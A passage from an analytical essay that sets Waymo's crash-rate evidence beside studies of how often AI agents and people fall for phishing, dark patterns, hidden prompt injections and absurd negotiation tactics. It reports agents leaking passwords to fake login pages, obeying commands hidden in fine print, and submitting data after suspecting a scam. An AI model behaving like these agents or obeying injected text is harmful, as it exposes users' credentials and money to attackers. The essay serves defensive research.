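| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row is based on few crashes. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Crashes with any injury are more common, about 183 against an expected 1,024, so their interval is narrower, about 79% to 85%.

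### How Waymo makes the comparison fair

Crashes are harder to count for human drivers than for self-driving cars. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles, and until 2025 they had to report any physical contact. Data on human drivers comes mostly from the police, who never hear about many minor crashes. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which both sets of records capture fairly well.

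The benchmark also accounts for where Waymo drives. It uses police records and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's taxis drive most. This matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 on the Phoenix one. A robotaxi with three injury crashes per million miles would be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix.

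NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates of serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

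Even the unit of counting can reverse a result, as it can with attack success rates. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once every 100 miles has the same record as these drivers, but it looks twice as dangerous if their rate is given as one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles for both its robotaxis and human drivers.

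Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, by Kusano and colleagues. One covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes recorded by police. The other extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

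The best independent check comes from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that has not yet been peer reviewed. They read the companies' reports on their robotaxis and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. They judged 78% of 736 incidents too minor to report to the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

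These judgements are subjective, but they could be wrong in different ways from Waymo's correction, and both methods find a large reduction. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded that analysis by outsiders would be more credible than Waymo's own, but noted that anyone could use the data. Teoh and colleagues have since done part of that outside analysis.

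### Objections to the benchmark

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of them drive old cars. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is Waymo's most persistent critic on this point. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he calls it unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety features, driving slowly on good roads, with all human drivers in all conditions.

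Waymo has good evidence that the age of human-driven cars explains little of its safety advantage. In a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Its evidence is weaker on whether bad drivers explain the advantage. It tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

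The right benchmark depends on the question. A city that wants to know what would happen if robotaxis replaced its current traffic should compare them with its current drivers, including drunk drivers. A taxi company should compare them with professional drivers. Researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans made the second comparison in 2026 and reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers.

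Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, rejects that result. In one of the three crashes counted against Waymo, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla hit the line of cars at 98 miles per hour and killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. With only three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to more than 4. The report Miller disputes also compared crashes in other cities with driving in New York. It used people who drive for a living as its benchmark, but on different roads. Waymo's own benchmark covers the same roads but isn't limited to professional drivers. A company choosing between an agent and an accounts clerk would want a benchmark that matches both the job and the conditions in which it is done.

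Another objection is that some of Waymo's reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people to injure, because many of its cars are empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside when they crashed, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is aboard, have fallen by about as much as injuries.

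Koopman also warns that every software update or new city makes the past record a less reliable guide. Waymo pools results from many software versions because each version alone would have too few crashes to analyse. Its crash rates have stayed well below those of human drivers through years of updates, which is some reassurance about Waymo but not about other companies. Cruise, a rival, stopped driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Nobody can calculate comparable rates for most of Waymo's competitors, because no national rule requires them to publish their mileage.

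### Why deaths need hundreds of millions of miles

Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough to support one. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated the distance needed in a 2016 paper called *Driving to Safety*. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites the paper as an argument that side-by-side comparisons won't be enough and that regulators will need other measures.

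Suppose a car has the same probability *p* of a death in every mile, and that miles are independent of one another. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now suppose the car is exactly as dangerous as a human driver. If it drives so far that a death-free record would have only a 5% probability, and still has no deaths, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no worse than the human one. The required distance solves

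(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a very small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*. So *n* is about 3/*p*. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, RAND used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles.

The same equation also implies that after *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is useful for checking claims that a perfect record proves safety. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo has had no crashes with death or serious injury in 8.6 million miles, which its website displays as a 100% reduction. But the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human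 rate there of 0.22. The record is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show that Waymo is safer than human drivers there.

Any death increases the distance a car must drive to show that it is no worse than a human driver. By the same reasoning, a car with one death on its record needs about 435 million miles, and one with two needs about 580 million.

Koopman used a rounded version of this calculation in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week. At that pace, Waymo would have needed about 20 years without a death, so he dismissed its claims that it was already saving lives as hype. Waymo then grew much faster than he had assumed and has now driven nearly all of RAND's 275 million miles. But its cars have been in fatal crashes, so it can no longer prove its case with a record of no deaths unless it excludes the crashes that others caused.

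Koopman thinks crashes that weren't the robotaxi's fault should be counted too. A robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly may be hit from behind repeatedly without ever being at fault, but its passengers are still injured. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he divides each death equally among the vehicles involved. When Waymo had driven about 100 million miles, its share was a third of a death from a three-vehicle crash and a seventh from a seven-vehicle crash, or 0.47 in total. He compared this with 0.63 to 0.7 for a human driver and called the two roughly comparable, with far too little data for confidence.

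The comparison seems too harsh on Waymo. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the probability of at least one in that distance is 63%, but the expected number is one. A reader commented on Koopman's article that the national rate is 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles and that a perfect driver would still have about half that rate because of other people's mistakes, so 0.47 looks closer to perfect than to average. But two crashes are too few to settle the matter, and Koopman says in the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* that nobody will really know for about a billion miles.

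The evidence is therefore strong for injuries, fairly strong for serious injuries and weak for deaths. It covers only one company's cars, mostly on city streets without snow. Within those limits it is good, and supporters of AI agents would have a strong case if they had similar evidence.

### Whether agents have a mileage count

In one respect, a statistical comparison with humans would be easier for agents than for cars, because people fall for phishing far more often than they die on the road. If staff give up their passwords in response to 3% of phishing emails, as they did in some university drills, an agent would need to resist only about 100 attacks in a row to show that it does better. In the public challenge, some 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an OpenClaw assistant, which would put the attackers' success rate below 0.05% per email.

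However, the rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the result will be applied to. Waymo's miles meet the second condition almost by definition, since they come from real taxi rides on the roads where its cars will keep driving. The challenge emails all sought the same secret from the same assistant, and many probably used similar tricks. They are little evidence of how an agent that pays bills would handle one false invoice from a criminal. More such emails would lower the bound but wouldn't make it more relevant to that case.

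Showing that agents rarely cause disasters would also require observing them many times. For example, to show that an agent leaks a company's whole customer database less than once in ten million emails, someone would have to observe about 30 million emails without such a leak.

For agents, the natural equivalent of miles would be emails handled, payments processed or hours worked. Developers and their customers could get these numbers from their logs, but no developer appears to publish them together with a count of successful attacks. Contest figures count attacks rather than ordinary work, so they give the probability that an attack succeeds but not how many attacks an agent will meet in a month. Crashes per mile reflect both how often cars meet hazards and how often those hazards cause crashes, because the miles include the usual hazards of driving.

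Agents also change faster than cars. If pooling data from several years of Waymo's software is questionable, pooling results from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 is even more so, because the newer model resists some attacks much better. Developers would probably replace an agent's model before the agent had built up a long record.

### Who has to report a deceived agent

NHTSA's order gives the public a file of individual robotaxi crashes, each with a date, a place and usually a description. Outsiders can use it to check the companies' accounts. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read the reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag during a seven-month period. Teoh and colleagues complain that the file contains duplicates and that companies have blacked out parts of the descriptions, but they could still do their study.

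AI agents have no comparable reporting system. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require companies to notify regulators of many leaks of personal data, whether an agent or an employee was deceived. But a company may not have to report an agent that sends a stranger the plans for a new product, because the requirement depends on what leaked. These notifications also don't produce a public count of deceived agents. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but it covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so they would not have to report an assistant that forwards a customer list.

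Public information therefore depends on who chooses to disclose it. Much of it comes from security researchers, who have good reasons to publicise weaknesses they find. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Attacks on agents also happen outside the laboratory, as the phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants show, but finding such an email doesn't reveal how many agents obeyed it. The volunteer-run AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm from AI, which help show what can go wrong. These reports can't be used to calculate how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported or how much work the agents did without incident.

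A company may also fail to notice an agent's security failure. A crash dents the car and Waymo's sensors record the impact, but if an agent emails a password to an attacker, the log entry looks like the entry for any other email, and people may not notice it unless they have a reason to read it. The logs could make agents' failures easier to count than people's, but only if companies look through them.

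### Whether there is a matched human benchmark

Records of fraud against people are better, but they are incomplete. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints in 2024 of business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. Reported losses came to about $2.8 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. These are losses to real attackers, which phishing drills can't measure. But victims report voluntarily, and the FBI doesn't know how many fraudulent emails people received and ignored. There is no accepted correction for unreported fraud at work like the 32% that Waymo applies to injury crashes.

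For people, there is a count of losses but no count of attempts, and a separate failure rate from drills. For agents, there is a failure rate from contests and tests, but hardly any count of losses. Comparing the drills with the contests doesn't make up for the missing data, because they differ in the emails, the permissions and what counts as a failure.

In the car studies, human injury rates vary more than threefold between Phoenix and San Francisco, although the measure is the same and both groups are ordinary drivers. Click rates in the UC San Diego Health phishing drill varied even more with the choice of email. A threefold or fourfold difference between a contest and a drill could therefore come entirely from the attacks rather than from how easily the targets are deceived.

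### Road hazards don't study the car

Better records would reduce these problems but wouldn't remove the largest difference between cars and agents, which is that most hazards on the road are accidental. A child who runs out from behind a parked van doesn't pick the moment when the car's sensors work worst. How often a hazard occurs has almost nothing to do with how well the car copes with it, so last year's crash rate on a set of streets is a reasonable forecast of next year's.

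An attacker chooses which tricks to use, so if nine fail and the tenth gets an invoice paid, he will use the tenth again and may sell it to others. Finding a weakness therefore makes attacks that exploit it more common, and a low failure rate measured before the discovery can become useless within days. The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble those already tested, and attackers break that assumption. If 6,000 attack emails all fail, the rule bounds the success rate only for similar emails, and an attacker who has seen them fail will write something else.

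People sometimes interfere with driverless cars on purpose. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. A crowd in the city's Chinatown burned an empty Waymo in 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in 2025. Other drivers may test a robotaxi's reactions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a simulated collision in which another vehicle cut in front of a Waymo and immediately braked, behavior the company considered "consistent with antagonistic motive".

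Waymo's main safety statistics cover little of this. They count crashes by injury and airbag deployment, so they leave out a car that stops because of a cone or burns while standing still. If a driver deliberately braked in front of a Waymo and someone was hurt, the crash would count, but as an ordinary rear-end collision. The statistics can't show how Waymo's cars would perform if many people were trying to make them crash.

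So far, few people have had a reason to try to make a self-driving car crash. Someone who wants to do so has to be physically present, risks arrest and gains no money from it. An attacker who wants a company's passwords can email its agent from another country at almost no cost, and try again the next day. Waymo's safety record is therefore partly due to the lack of attackers, which can't be assumed for an agent with access to passwords.

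Like an agent's failure rate, a human operator's isn't fixed, because fraudsters study people too and improve their methods when they learn what works. The analogy with cars fails for both, since a driver's crash rate doesn't rise when someone discovers which situations confuse him.

The analogy works better for mistakes that involve no attacker, such as when the agent removed another customer from a waiting list to help its user. These mistakes come from the ordinary variety of requests, much as crashes come from ordinary traffic. A company could build a record like Waymo's fairly quickly by logging such mistakes per thousand tasks for both its agents and its staff. The record would show which group makes fewer mistakes, but not which is harder to trick.

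## Whether people and agents fail on the same attacks

Researchers need to aim the same attacks at people and agents doing the same job to find out which are harder to trick. No large contest appears to have done this. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes Gray Swan's largest contest yet, which opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Participants use indirect prompt injection, and all the targets are agents.

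Four smaller experiments from 2025 did test people and agents on the same manipulated websites. They mostly used dark patterns, designs that trick users into doing something they didn't intend, such as a checkout page with the box for paid insurance already ticked. Online shops use dark patterns more than criminals do, and victims usually lose a little money or some personal data. The results are therefore more relevant to an agent that buys supplies or books travel than to one that answers email.

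### The same websites for people and agents

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 200 people and six agents. The researchers used 600 tasks on websites that a language model had built and 100 on saved copies of real websites. A typical task was to buy a bouquet for under $30 on a page that had already selected premium shipping. A person or agent failed if the trick worked, even if they bought the right flowers. The researchers didn't warn people that the pages contained tricks. Both groups completed almost every task on versions of the model-built websites without tricks.

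*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 people and five agents on 55 live shopping, travel and similar websites. A browser extension inserted nine kinds of dark pattern into the pages, and 25 of the 29 people thought the inserted patterns belonged to the websites.

*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested more hostile attacks, including links to phishing pages. The study took 39 tasks from 19 websites, including airline, health service and government sites, and made six versions of each task, one per attack. Six agents went through all 234 pages, and 39 people did six pages each.

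| Test | People | Agents | People's failure rate | Agents' failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patterns on built websites | 200 | 6 | 31% | 60–79% |
| Dark patterns on saved copies of real websites | 200 | 6 | 33% | 55–71% |
| Dark patterns inserted into live websites | 29 | 5 | 33% | 32–38% |
| Hostile attacks, average of all six | 39 | 6 | 60% | 17–50% |

Agents failed about twice as often as people in the first experiment, about equally often in the second and less often in the third. The test design explains some of this variation. For the built websites, Cuvin and colleagues let an agent attempt each task and used the result to make the trick harder. They didn't do the same with people, so this probably put the agents at a disadvantage. But agents also did much worse than people on the copies of real websites, where the researchers hadn't adjusted the tricks.

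Chen and colleagues told both people and agents to protect the user's privacy. But they gave the people an invented identity and paid them $3, so participants had little to lose by typing in a credit score that wasn't theirs. People would probably be more careful with their own data. The participants in the live-website experiment had a median age of 25 and all shopped online every week, so they may have been better than average at spotting tricks.

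The choice of attacks probably matters more than any of this. The results for each type of attack show where people and agents perform similarly and where they differ.

### Tricks that fool both

People and agents both did badly when they had to undo a preselected choice or look for information that the page didn't display clearly. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, hidden information, such as an obscured cost, fooled people 82% of the time and agents 85% to 92% of the time. Preselected options fooled people 56% of the time and agents 63% to 87%. Confusing wording, such as a double negative, fooled people 53% of the time and agents 48% to 66%.

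People and agents both did better against more obvious tricks. Wording that tried to make the user feel guilty worked on people 15% of the time and on agents 3% to 17% of the time. Agents did somewhat worse than people on some tricks and better on others, but no difference between people and an agent on a single kind of trick was statistically significant.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a smaller experiment with 22 people, six agents and 16 tricks. About 11 people faced each trick without help. Two thirds left a harmful default setting in place and 80% missed hidden information, but nobody gave in to false urgency or shaming. The agents struggled with the same tricks as the people did and avoided the same obvious ones.

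People and agents failed for different reasons, though. People skimmed the page for whatever stood out, or complied because such requests are common on websites. Agents concentrated on finishing the task. When a website added an extra item to the basket, 70% of people noticed and corrected it. Agents in similar situations sometimes noted the problem in their reasoning but carried on, because fixing it wasn't part of the task.

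If people and agents fail for different reasons, a person who supervises an agent might catch tricks that would fool either alone. Tang and colleagues tested this by showing the same participants recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, and letting them stop it. On 14 of the 16 tricks, the participants did at least as well as when they worked alone. They avoided harmful defaults 80% of the time, compared with 33% alone. They often stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. But they noticed fewer tricks than when they worked alone, because they watched the agent and paid less attention to the rest of the page. This gives some support to AI Now's concern about inattentive reviewers.

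### Tricks on which the experiments disagree

People and agents differ most clearly on false claims of popularity, such as invented reviews. Cuvin and colleagues found that these claims fooled people 18% of the time and agents 60% to 94% of the time. In the live-website experiment, however, such claims fooled people 9% of the time and agents only 6% to 7%.

The instructions may explain this. One task in the first experiment was to buy the "best" air fryer. This leaves the agent to decide what "best" means, so it may treat any claim about a product as useful evidence. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed a pop-up promoting one of the air fryers, but later took the promotion as a hint that the product was worthwhile and chose it. Guo and colleagues instead wrote instructions specific enough that an agent wouldn't need to ask questions. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right,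 a company could protect its purchasing agent from some tricks by telling it exactly what to buy.

Pop-ups and other obstacles also gave mixed results. Cuvin and colleagues found that obstacles that got in the way of a task worked on people 44% of the time and on agents 86% to 100% of the time. They suggest that agents tend to follow official-looking instructions in pop-ups that people usually ignore. On the live websites, pop-up advertisements worked on people only 14% of the time. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 7% of them when they could read the page's code as well as a screenshot, and 34% when they had only the screenshot. For advertisements that looked like ordinary buttons, they failed 53% of the time with the code and 16% without it. Each of these rates for agents comes from only about 30 attempts, and the differences weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that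 one model can have different weaknesses in different software.

Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are easier to trick, which would undermine the forecast that agents will soon be safer than people. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and the failure rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer raised its failure rate from 37.6% to 71.2%.

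However, the smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks. In at least roughly half of its attempts, it neither completed the task nor fell for the trick, so it may often have got lost before the trick could work. A more capable agent gets further, so it has more chances to be fooled. The trend also doesn't hold for all the agents in the experiment. GPT-5 failed less often than the older GPT-4o (70.8% compared with 78.5%), and longer reasoning made no difference to OpenAI's o3.

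Warnings helped, but the GPT-4o agent still failed 59.6% of the time after the researchers added a description of dark patterns to its instructions and told it to avoid them. That was nearly twice the failure rate of people who had received no warning. Having a second model check each page for tricks helped more, especially against false urgency and claims of popularity.

### Fine print, default settings and emotional appeals

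The fine-print study gives the clearest evidence that people and agents can have opposite weaknesses. In its main attack, a privacy policy pops up before the user can finish the task. The policy contains a command to hand over sensitive data and a plausible reason for doing so.

| Attack | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in fine print | 90% | 18–74% |
| Form fields asking for irrelevant private data | 74% | 8–77% |
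| Link to a phishing page | 38% | 0–38% |
| Paid subscription already switched on | 77% | 74–100% |
| Emotional appeal to switch on a subscription | 69% | 0–3% |
| Link that freezes the page | 10% | 0–18% |

Each rate comes from 39 attempts and could be off by up to about 15 points, but the results for the two subscription attacks are further apart than that. Agents ignored everything outside the task, so they mostly left the subscription switch as they found it. If the page had already switched the subscription on, they usually submitted the form and paid for it. If it was off, an emotional appeal almost never got them to switch it on, though it worked on more than two thirds of people.

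For the first of these attacks, default subscriptions, the paper gives a human failure rate of 77% in its table but 36% in its text. The attack works mainly on agents if the lower figure is right, and on both people and agents if the higher one is. The other experiments found that 56% and 67% of people fell for similar defaults, which suggests that the attack works on both but somewhat more often on agents.

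The fine-print results are also hard to compare because failure was defined differently for people and agents. A person failed by accepting the policy and then entering inappropriate data, whether or not they had read the command. An agent failed only if it carried out the command. People also entered irrelevant private data 74% of the time when a form simply asked for it, so the fine print may have contributed little to their 90% failure rate. The fine print made much more difference to most agents. GPT-4o entered such data in 23% of the plain forms but obeyed 67% of the fine-print commands. DeepSeek's rates were 26% and 72%. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed about three quarters of the time with or without the fine print.

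Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people and agents read. People skip legal text, while an agent processes all of it and gives a sentence in the small print as much weight as a large button. In the experiment, 38 of the 39 people accepted the policy, so a company couldn't rely on them to stop an agent from doing the same.

Operator resisted these attacks best, but it completed only 26% to 51% of its tasks, depending on the attack. The other agents usually completed more than 70%, and people completed all their tasks. Some of Operator's safety may therefore come from stopping early, which would be acceptable in a payments department but not in one that has to answer hundreds of customers a day.

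### Agents that suspect a scam and carry on

The remaining studies tested attacks only on agents, so they can show that an attack works on agents but not that it works less well on people. For *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (2026), Roy, Halder and colleagues built 91 scam websites. They gave agents a user's personal details, including a payment card, a social security number and a password, and recorded what the agents submitted over about 7,500 sessions.

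With no advice about privacy, the agents gave critical data to the scammers in 72.7% of sessions on average, ranging from 54.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers told the agents to stop and consider whether the site was safe before submitting anything, the average fell to 49.4%. The instruction helped some models far more than others, and Llama 4 Scout still gave up critical data in 77.4% of sessions.

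More surprisingly, agents with this instruction still submitted critical data in 35.9% of the sessions where their reasoning flagged the site as suspicious. Some agents reasoned that they had done their checks and could now proceed. Others relied on the site's own assurance that the form was secure.

People also fall for dark patterns they are aware of, but a person who thought a website was a scam would probably type in their social security number less than a third of the time. This is a guess, because nobody tested people on these websites. All four models were small or cheap by 2026 standards, and larger models might act more reliably on the signs of a scam they detect.

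1Password, which makes a password manager, built a benchmark called SCAM because of the same gap between recognising a threat and avoiding it. SCAM tests agents while they read email and fill in passwords. *1Password’s new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (1P_Blake, 2026) notes that a modern model almost always answers correctly when asked whether an email is dangerous. But in one test, one of the most capable models then available opened a phishing link, took the real password from the vault and typed it into the fake login page, ten seconds after the user asked it to check the inbox.

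This weakens the argument from high detection rates such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, because a company needs to know what an agent does after it recognises phishing. Some of the models that Tan and colleagues tested had the opposite gap, missing many more phishing emails than they complied with, so detection rates don't reliably predict compliance.

### Whether urgency and subtlety matter to agents

Scammers put people under time pressure because it works. Roy and colleagues tested whether it also works on agents by building pairs of scam websites that differed only in features such as countdown timers. The timers had no detectable effect. It also made little difference whether an injected instruction was visible or hidden, or whether the site used a form or a chat.

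Across all the websites, agents gave up more data to subtle scams than to blatant ones, but this comparison was misleading because the researchers had happened to build the subtle scams in categories where agents leaked more anyway. In matched pairs, agents gave up data 7.2 percentage points less often to the subtle version. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that blatant scams work better. Many tests of agents have no matched pairs that would reveal such an error.

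False urgency did seem to matter in the experiment by Cuvin and colleagues, where it worked on agents 50% to 88% of the time and on people 23% of the time. But they compared pages with an urgent message to pages with no trick. A message that a product is about to sell out also draws attention to that product, which may be what influenced the agents. Roy and colleagues tested pressure alone better, by adding time pressure to websites that were already deceptive.

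In one scenario Varonis tested, an email agent sent passwords to a supposed team lead. Varonis blames the urgency of the request, because the agent put a production problem ahead of checking who was asking. But the same agent also sent out the customer list in reply to a casual request with no emergency. Both requests looked like normal work from a colleague.

### Requests from a supposed colleague

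The Varonis agent did much better when the deception was technical. Both models it ran on, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, consistently identified attempts to impersonate Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud service. They also refused to authorise a malicious timesheet app. When sent a fake gift card offer, the agent opened the phishing site and tried to redeem the card, but entered made-up credentials. When the site rejected them, the agent recognised the scam and stopped. With an explicit warning about phishing in its instructions, it blocked the offer immediately.

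The same warning didn't prevent either of the failures involving a colleague. Varonis concludes that agents are already better than many users at spotting fake websites, but worse at judging whether a colleague is behaving normally. This is close to what Schneier and Raghavan argue about context. Varonis's conclusion is plausible, but its test covered only four scenarios and had no human participants. The visits to phishing sites also carry some risk, since they reveal that someone is reading the mailbox and let the attacker show the agent anything.

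Believable requests work on people too. More than half the participants in the study by Heiding and colleagues clicked a link in a personalised email, though that is much less serious than sending someone the company's passwords. Agents don't always fall for such requests. Deception alone usually failed against GPT-5.4 on the Chinese-language tasks that He and colleagues set. Nobody has sent the Varonis request to a group of engineers to see how many would comply.

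The emails that Tan and colleagues refined against particular agents are further evidence that a plausible message can defeat a model that resists ordinary phishing. The agents' perfect record on old public phishing emails doesn't show that they would resist a new campaign, because the models may have seen those emails, or similar ones, in training. The researchers didn't send the refined emails to people, who might have found them no more convincing than ordinary phishing.

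### Attacks that people wouldn't see or believe

Some attacks can't work on people because people never see them. A University of Washington team studied seven web browsers with built-in agents and successfully attacked one, ChatGPT Atlas. Browsers normally prevent a website from reading another site's data, even when one is embedded in the other, like an advertisement on an email page. An agent that can read both sites can copy information from one to the other. The embedded site can include an instruction to do this that a person looking at the page wouldn't notice.

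The team found conditions that would allow similar attacks in three other browsers. David Kohlbrenner, one of the researchers, said that agents are still open to attacks that "human users wouldn't fall for". The team didn't test people, but it didn't need to for instructions hidden in a page's code, which users don't normally see. It also found that some agents mixed information from different websites in their memory. An agent might ignore a suspicious instruction at first, then follow it later when its notes no longer show where the instruction came from.

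Other attacks are visible but seem too silly to fool a person. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks at Microsoft in a simulated market where one agent sold coffee beans to another. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller, so the seller lost money at any lower price. When two copies of the model negotiated without special tactics, all 1,000 rounds ended in a deal that benefited both sides.

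The researchers then had a model invent about 30,000 negotiating tactics based on 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on unrelated subjects. Buyers claimed, for example, that an international treaty capped the price of coffee, or that a mathematical limit in their payment software kept them from offering more. Some sellers accepted these claims and sold at a loss, but aggressive demands and emotional appeals often failed. The experiments used GPT-5.1, and the team reports a similar weakness in GPT-5.4.

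Huang and colleagues think this happens because developers train models to resist attacks that work on people. Tactics that would fool few people rarely appear in the training data or in tests by human attackers, so models get little training in resisting them. If so, making agents better at resisting scams that work on people won't necessarily protect them from these other tactics.

The explanation is a hypothesis, and the researchers give no human failure rate. They also cite journalists who persuaded an AI running a vending machine to give away snacks, partly by showing it forged official documents, and say a human seller would have dismissed the attempt. That seems too confident, since forged documents fool people too. A human seller who faced thousands of strange tactics might also accept a few, though the coffee treaty would probably fail.

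### Which attacks work on whom

The evidence supports a rough division into three groups, but some of the placements are much firmer than others.

| Attack | Works mainly on | Strength of the evidence | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mass phishing emails | People | Moderate: clear results for both, but on different emails | Six email agents from 2026; Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Emotional appeals to sign up | People | Weak: a large gap in one experiment, little or none in another | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others from 2024–25 |
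| Instructions hidden from human readers | Agents | Strong on who is exposed, but success rates vary greatly | Many, including agents in 2026 browsers |
| Absurd claims | Agents | Weak: no test on people | GPT-5.1 |
| False popularity and obstacles | Agents | Weak: a large gap in one experiment, little or none in others | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Default settings, hidden costs and confusing wording | Both | Strong: similar results in several experiments | Several models from 2024–25 |
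| Forms asking for irrelevant private data | Both | Moderate: one test on both, one on agents alone | Models from 2024–25; four small models from 2025–26 |
| Believable requests from a colleague | Both | Moderate: both fail, but nobody has compared them directly | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |

An attack can work mainly on agents without working on them often. In OpenAI's tests, indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 4% of the time, but they still belong in this group because people are hardly exposed to them.

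The matched experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated them with GPT-5.6 or anything newer. The agents' results may therefore be out of date, especially for attacks that developers have since used in training. The human results should stay accurate for longer. When people and agents fail on different attacks for a structural reason, such as text that only the agent can read, that difference is also more likely to last than the exact failure rates.

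The way a company sets up its agent can change whether an attack works mainly on people or mainly on agents. With the instructions that *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* found harmful, email agents failed far more often than people do in phishing simulations, although the human figures come from other studies that used different emails. Phishing that works mainly on people may therefore work mainly on agents if their instructions are badly chosen.

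Attackers can also target people and agents at once. When a person and an agent share an inbox, a phishing email aimed at both, like those Mascellino describes, succeeds if either falls for it.

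## How an average failure rate can rank the two groups wrongly

People fall for some attacks that agents resist, and agents fall for some that people never see, so which group has the lower average failure rate depends on how many attacks of each type a test includes. A test with many false invoices and few hidden instructions favours agents, and the reverse mix favours people, even if neither group's behaviour changes.

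### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Divide the attacks in a test into *n* types. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of attacks that belong to type *i*, and *f*ᵢ the failure rate on that type. The overall failure rate is then

*R* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

where the shares add up to 1. Together, the shares make up the attack mix. The failure rates depend on the target, but the mix depends on the attackers, or on whoever designed the test.

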